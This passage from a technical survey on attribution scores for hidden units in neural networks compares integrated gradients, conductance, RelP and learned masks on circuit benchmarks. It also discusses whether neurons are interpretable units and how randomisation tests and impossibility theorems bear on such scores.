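| IG-inputs, components | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP is described as the best method here, but on average it only ties with attribution patching, the plain product of gradient and difference, even though the comparison used the best of several RelP variants. On names and arithmetic, every gradient method for connections is close to perfect, so these tasks can't be used to rank them. For whole components, the errors are much larger, and IG-inputs has a slight advantage.

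*Matryoshka attribution* includes conductance itself in new runs on MIB, measured by CPR. The next table covers whole components. The overall average includes 12 combinations of model and task, and both arithmetic columns are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Score | Overall CPR | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
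| Conductance | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| IG-inputs, 30 steps | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Replacing each component in turn | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.20 |

Conductance does no better than a random order on arithmetic, probably because it was run with too few steps. Judging by the number of backward passes, it used five, and IG-inputs also did poorly with five. With ten steps, IG-inputs improved from 0.48 to 1.22 on addition, and 30 steps brought no further gain. The paper doesn't report a result for conductance with ten steps, but it would probably have improved too, since the two formulas otherwise agree closely on MIB.

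For connections between components, going from five steps to ten raised the CPR of IG-inputs only from 1.56 to 1.61. Hanna and colleagues also needed only a few steps to score connections. For whole components, however, five steps are clearly too few.

For the last row of the table, *Matryoshka attribution* replaced each component's activation with its counterfactual value, one component at a time, and ranked the components by the effect. Gradient × difference is a linear approximation of this effect, and the approximation accounts for most of the drop from 1.15 to 0.46. Real replacement also scored below IG-inputs, 1.15 against 1.30, but that gap comes entirely from the task with two names in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the other ten combinations of task and model, real replacement did slightly better on average than ten-step IG.

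Redundancy, as in the min(y₁ + y₂, 1) example, could explain the exceptions, although the paper doesn't test this. The objection that removing components one at a time is the wrong guide to a circuit therefore seems to matter for some behaviours and hardly at all for others.

### Individual neurons and arithmetic

*Matryoshka attribution* extends the benchmark to the feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the four types of agreement sentence and four kinds of arithmetic (addition, and calculations with months, weekdays and hours). It also adds a measure called compactness, because half of the CPR integral covers circuits that contain more than half of the model, which are of little interest to someone looking for a few important neurons. Compactness is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the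 range from 0.1% to 1% of the neurons counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

The following figures are averages over the four tasks of each kind. AttnLRP is a method related to RelP that also passes credit through the attention weights.

| Score | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic | CPR, agreement | CPR, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.81 | 1.13 |
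| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| Gradient × difference | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| Random order | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Gradient × difference is almost as good as IG for agreement. For arithmetic, it is much worse at finding small circuits even though its CPR is slightly higher, so someone who looked only at CPR would pick the wrong method for finding a few important neurons.

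A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that arithmetic requires the model to combine two quantities, so a neuron's effect depends on what the other neurons are doing. The gradient at the original prompt reflects that effect in only one state of the other neurons. In agreement sentences, the number of the subject may pass through the network more linearly. The results for whole components fit this explanation, since gradient × difference was close to random on addition and subtraction, while ten-step IG was not.

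### Learned masks

Instead of calculating a score from a formula, researchers can also train one. They give each unit a mask weight αⱼ between 0 and 1, which blends the unit's activation yⱼ with its counterfactual value y′ⱼ, and adjust the weights by gradient descent so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few units as possible. Earlier methods of this kind need a separate training run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka attribution* trains a single ranking for all sizes with

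$$y_j^{*}=\alpha_j\,y_j+(1-\alpha_j)\,y'_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\sigma(s_j+c_k),\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=k$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and sⱼ is the unit's score. In each training step, the algorithm:

1. Draws a random budget k, the number of units to keep.
2. Finds the constant cₖ for which the mask weights add up to k.
3. Runs the model with the blended activations.
4. Changes the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

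The method is closely related to IG. All scores start at zero, so in the first step every unit has the same mask weight t = k/N, where N is the number of units. The gradient for a unit's score is then its gradient × difference, computed with all activations blended between the two prompts in the same proportion, minus the average over all units. Random budgets spread t between 0 and 1, so the expected first update is a version of IG-inputs that weights each point on the path in proportion to t(1 − t), giving the middle more weight. Later steps differ from IG because the mask already keeps some units more fully than others, so each unit's score comes to depend on which others are likely to remain.

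Training greatly improves CPR. Without it, CPR scored 1.33 on the whole components of MIB, about the same as IG. After training on 500 examples, it scored 2.06 and beat ten-step IG on all 12 combinations of model and task. On addition it scored 1.67, compared with 1.22 for IG. On MIB's official leaderboard, the version of CPR for connections averages 5.6, and the runner-up averages 1.95.

For individual neurons, which method does better depends on the measure. DBM is an older mask method that pushes the mask weights towards 0 or 1 and penalises the number of units it keeps.

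| Score | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic | CPR, agreement | CPR, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.81 | 1.13 |
| DBM | 0.26 | 0.23 | 6.05 | 3.48 |
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 0.63 | 0.49 | 6.50 | 5.94 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 0.69 | 0.54 | 4.66 | 3.13 |

A CPR of 6 means that the kept neurons favour the right answer about six times as strongly as the full model does, averaged over circuit sizes. Training achieves this largely by leaving out neurons that support the wrong answer, much as the VGG16 experts recognised more chainsaws than the full network. Such a circuit is valuable for changing a model's behaviour, but it is misleading as an account of what the model normally does, and CMD would penalise it heavily.

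Learned masks also have a built-in advantage because they are trained on the quantity that the test measures, with the same kind of ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* reports results for three training goals and IG on ten tasks with whole components. Masks trained on the logit difference had a CPR of 1.67, compared with 1.26 for those trained on the probability of the right answer and 0.98 for those trained to match the full model's predictions. IG scored 1.17. Compactness was 0.52 for all three training goals and 0.50 for IG. Most of the learned masks' lead in CPR therefore comes from optimising the logit difference itself, and training does little to improve compactness.

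To check the methods independently of the benchmark's measures, the paper uses neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already identified with interventions. These neurons are in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and help to compute the answers to the four arithmetic tasks. IG ranked them very high. The Matryoshka method did too, but only with suitable settings for the training algorithm. With the usual settings, it found them no more often than chance. DBM also did no better than chance, although its CPR on arithmetic was three times that of IG.

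IG looks weaker on the known attention heads in GPT-2's name task. The methods largely agree on these heads, except for one in layer 9. AttnLRP and the learned masks rank it high, while IG ranks it among the lowest, as does measuring the effect of actually replacing its activation.

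## What hidden-unit scores add to input saliency

A reliable ranking of hidden units is worth computing only if it adds information that an input map lacks. IG gives equal scores to any two networks that compute the same function, so an IG map can't show how a network computes its output. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ in two hidden units and adds them, while another adds x₂ and x₃, then multiplies the sum by x₁. For the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1), the IG scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 1/2 and 1/2 in both networks. In the first network, the two products have a conductance of 1 each. In the second, x₁ and the sum x₂ + x₃ have a conductance of 1 each.

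The two sets of conductances have the same values but belong to different units, so we can't learn anything from them without also finding out what the units compute.

### Rankings that carry over to new images

Leino and colleagues tested whether rankings of hidden units carry over to new images better than rankings of pixels do. They took images from five randomly selected ImageNet classes, removed features in order of importance, and recorded how fast VGG16's output for the predicted class fell. They ranked the input features by IG and the 4,096 units of the first fully connected layer by internal influence. For each kind of feature, they compared a ranking computed for the individual image with one averaged over the whole class.

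The class-wide ranking worked almost as well as the individual ranking for hidden units, but clearly worse for input features. A researcher can therefore rank the hidden units once per class and apply that ranking to new images, as with the VGG16 experts.

The output also fell faster when Leino and colleagues removed hidden units than when they removed input features. They take this as a sign that the units correspond to class-specific concepts, but the two removals are not directly comparable. An image has about 150,000 input values, and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing 1% of them may lose very little. The two rankings also came from different methods. The comparison between individual and class-wide rankings avoids these problems because it uses only one kind of feature.

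The choice of layer probably helped, because each unit in a fully connected layer receives signals from the whole image and can respond to a wheel in any position. A unit in a convolutional layer covers only one region, so its importance should shift with the object, much as a pixel's does. In convolutional layers, it makes more sense to rank whole filters across a class than individual units. When Leino and colleagues compared "sports car" with "convertible", the most influential filter picked out the top of the car in most of the photographs they show.

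### Dividing a saliency map among units

Computing a unit's conductance for every pixel gives the unit its own saliency map, and the maps of all the units in a layer add up to the IG map.

Dhamdhere and colleagues drew such maps for filters in the image classifier Inception. One filter in an early layer highlighted glare on objects of many classes, and one in a middle layer highlighted red regions. An IG map of a shiny red object would merge the glare and the red regions. They also selected filters with high conductance for particular classes. One selected for meerkats seemed to focus on the eyes and also had high conductance on pictures of titi monkeys. Another, selected for cheeseburgers, responded to the bread-like surface, which bagels also have.

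One suggestion is to have people label the filters by hand and then generate explanations such as "half of the prediction was because of shape, and about 20% because of glare". Completeness ensures that the percentages add up to 100, but they can still be hard to interpret. For example, if a small network has two hidden units with conductances of 3 and −2, the output rises by 1, so the units account for 300% and −200% of the change.

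Dhamdhere and colleagues asked whether a sentiment classifier has filters for negation. In the sentence "this is not good", they found three filters with high conductance that came mainly from the words "not good". They then took about 4,000 sentences from film reviews and read those on which any of the three had high conductance. Many contained a negation or a weakened judgement, such as "mildly amusing", but some contained neither. A different set of filters had high conductance for "not bad" and also responded to phrases such as "never boring".

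An input saliency map can show that both "not" and "good" matter, but it can't show whether the network processes them together or uses the same filters for "not bad". The evidence that these filters are dedicated to negation is limited. Dhamdhere and colleagues present examples with high conductance, but they don't report how many negated sentences the filters missed or how removing the filters affects such sentences.

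The 2018 preprint by Dhamdhere and colleagues also reports that, across the 4,000 sentences, almost every one of this classifier's 256 filters contributed only to positive sentiment or only to negative sentiment. The network's design may partly explain this pattern. A ReLU filter's activation is never negative, and only ten neurons lie between the filters and the logit. If those neurons respond almost linearly, as the accuracy of gradient × activation suggests, the later weights largely determine the sign of each filter's effect.

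We can also start from a region of the IG map and ask which units produced it. Lundstrom and colleagues add up a unit's conductance over the set S of pixels in the region:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_S^{\,j}(x)=\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)$$

They tried this on a picture with two traffic lights. They drew a box around the right-hand light, ranked the units of a convolutional layer by their conductance for the pixels in the box, and set the top 1% to zero. For comparison, they also removed the top 1% by total conductance.

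| Units removed | Confidence in the class | Where the new IG map is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | .9809 | On and around the right-hand light |
| Top 1% for the right-hand light | .9958 | On the left-hand light |
| Top 1% by total conductance | .9391 | Scattered over a broad area |

Removing more units in the order given by the ranking for the right-hand light left the confidence high until about half the layer was gone, but removing them in order of total conductance made it fall quickly. The right-hand light apparently wasn't necessary for high confidence, even though the original IG map was concentrated there. The left-hand light was enough, much as either unit is enough when the output is min(y₁ + y₂, 1).

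The experiment is good evidence that the method finds units tied to a region, but weaker evidence that it finds units tied to a concept. Units in a convolutional layer have fixed positions, so if the highest-ranked ones were mostly over the right-hand light, removing them would be much like painting over the light in the picture.

### Steps that are not in the input

Input saliency is least informative when the answer depends on something the input doesn't mention. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas. Both procedures depend on the words of the question, such as "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and an input map can assign importance only to those words.

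Arora and colleagues looked for the intermediate step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used RelP with a reference of zero to divide the sum of the five highest logits among the neurons, and kept the 257 with a score of at least 0.5% of the total. The 23 they picked from these by hand form the six groups that they later steered:

| Group | Neurons | Layers, numbered from 0 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0 and 5 |
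| "State" | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| "Capital" | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| "Texas" | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| "Say Austin" | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The layers are consistent with a chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but the steering experiments are stronger evidence. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. There would be little reason to expect this if the model had only memorised "Austin" for Dallas.

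Arora and colleagues then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of the same kind. They multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model identifies the state and recalls its capital in separate steps, and that the neuron contributes to the second step.

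The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model, using features learned by a second network instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues call the match striking. But they selected the 23 neurons by hand after the earlier study had published its categories, which makes a match more likely. The other 234 neurons also have high scores, and the six groups don't explain what those neurons do.

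### What a score leaves out

Dhamdhere and colleagues state that their claims are "about importance, and not about interpretability". In every example so far, researchers determined what a unit meant by looking at pictures, reading sentences or using descriptions written by a language model, rather than from its importance score.

Such descriptions can be imprecise. In the Texas example, the description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and that of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Descriptions can also miss what a neuron does to the output, because most are based on the texts that activate it. Which texts activate it depends on h, the part of the network below the layer, while an importance score depends on the neuron's effect on the output, which g determines.

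*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention "John". Someone who found this neuron near the top of a ranking and relied on the description would miss its role in both answers.

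Shone and Dunlap instead interpret what a neuron adds. In a transformer, each feed-forward neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the signal that later layers receive. A negative activation adds the opposite of the vector. The "John" neuron adds the name only when its activation is negative, so even an accurate description of its positive activations would not help explain this effect.

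### Are neurons the right units?

A correct description of a hidden neuron may have to include unrelated features. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An importance score for this neuron can still be correct on a single image, but an average over many images combines its scores for both features, and a high average doesn't show which feature the network used.

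The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped scoring neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features can be easier to interpret, but the autoencoder only approximates the original activations, which leaves part of the model's computation in an error term that nobody can interpret.

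Some of the evidence against using neurons as the units of circuits may have come from scoring the output of each feed-forward block instead of the activations inside it. Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller when they scored the activations inside. With RelP, these circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The block's output is a vector m, and each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of the neuron activations:

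$$m_k=\sum_j W_{kj}\,y_j$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. If a single neuron carries all the relevant information, a circuit of neurons needs only that neuron. But the neuron usually changes nearly all 4,096 coordinates a little, so a circuit of coordinates may need most of them. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping information in individual neurons, but nothing similar favors aligning it with single output coordinates.

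In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata thinks a neuron's jobs usually develop from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

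These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Weak activations tend to add related topics. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion in November by examining what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could contribute two unrelated concepts in different texts but never both at once. Their finding is more relevant to a score on a single prompt, but for a score averaged over many prompts, we also need Cammarata's claim to be true.

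Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that strong activations matter most, since setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested to zero raised Qwen's loss by only 2.9%. But they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

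Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to both essays, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word or word fragment to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of standard, non-mixture models compared. A complete account of one prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. This doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are understandable, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

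Importance scores are useful here because they let researchers ask a narrower question. About 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement because the score measured only the model's preference for one verb form over the other, not everything else it does to process the sentence.

Neurons can also be useful without such scores. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. This supports using neurons as units, though it doesn't test the scores.

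### Would hidden-unit scores pass a randomisation test?

Two objections to input attribution may also apply to hidden units. The first comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network has learned. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, barely changed when the upper layers became random. Plain gradients passed the test. IG maps still looked like the input image, largely because IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

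Grad-CAM also passed, and this result is the closest thing to a test of hidden-unit scores because Grad-CAM multiplies filter activations by averaged gradients. But Adebayo and colleagues compared the final heatmaps, which add up all the filters, not the filter rankings. Nobody seems to have published such a test for rankings by conductance, internal influence or gradient × activation.

The test would need some changes for hidden units. We could randomise g, the part of the network above the layer, because the units would still compute the same quantities from the input. Randomising h, the part below the layer, would change what each unit computes, so comparing a unit's scores before and after would be meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues' second test, in which they trained a network on shuffled labels, has the same difficulty. Both networks take the same pixels as input, so pixel scores can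 be compared, but their hidden units don't correspond to each other.

Multiplying by the activation could also make a ranking look too stable, just as multiplying by the pixel value does for IG maps. Suppose 10 of the 100 ReLU units in a layer are active. Gradient × activation gives the other 90 a score of zero, whatever g is. The ten active units are then the top ten by absolute score before and after we randomise g, as long as their gradients are all nonzero. A fair test would therefore compare only the active units and keep the signs of their scores. Internal influence avoids this problem because it doesn't include the activation.

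There is indirect evidence that the scores depend on g. In the sentiment classifier, gradient × activation and conductance predicted the effects of ablation much better than activation alone. A score that ignored the upper layers could use only h to predict these effects.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

The second objection is mathematical and applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as IG. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for inferring a model's behavior near the input from the scores alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This includes inferring whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly.

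Conductance is complete and linear in g, so the argument carries over if we treat the hidden units as the features and allow g to be any function in a rich class. We can see the problem by comparing three outputs for two units whose activations rise together from 0 to 1:

| Output | Conductance of each unit | Gradient for each unit at the end | Drop in output when one unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
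| min(y₁ + y₂, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (y₁ + y₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y₁y₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

All three outputs rise from 0 to 1, and the conductances are identical. We can't tell from the conductances alone whether removing a unit would leave the output at 1 or reduce it to 0.

Conductance may not even show whether a small increase in a unit's activation would raise or lower the output. Suppose a single unit's activation y rises from 0 to 1, and the output is 1.5y − 2.5 ReLU(y − 0.8). The output climbs to 1.2 at y = 0.8 and then falls to 1. The unit's conductance is 1, the same as if the output were y, but increasing y slightly above 1 would lower the output.

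These examples need a g that can bend between the baseline and the actual activation. In the last hidden layer of many classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the units, so g can't bend. A unit's conductance is then its weight times its change in activation:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}=w_j\,(y_j-y'_j)$$

If the activation has changed, dividing the unit's score by that change gives the weight, which we can use to calculate the effect of any change to the unit. Neither the theorem's condition nor its conclusion holds here. The objection becomes relevant in earlier layers, where g contains more nonlinear functions, but this doesn't mean that a trained network behaves like the worst case.

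The theorem also doesn't cover scores that lack completeness, such as internal influence. If its distribution contains only the actual input, internal influence is the gradient there, which measures the response to a small change, as the table shows. It doesn't measure the response to larger changes, as we saw with saturation. IG-activations is complete and linear when the layer is a complete cut, so the objection applies to it as much as to conductance.

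Nobody seems to have measured how often trained networks produce such failures for hidden units. The ablation studies suggest that conductance is usually far better than guessing, since it correlated strongly with the effects of removing single filters. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee for every possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model repeatedly. For a hidden unit, that means running the model once for each activation value of interest, with the unit set to that value, and recording the output.
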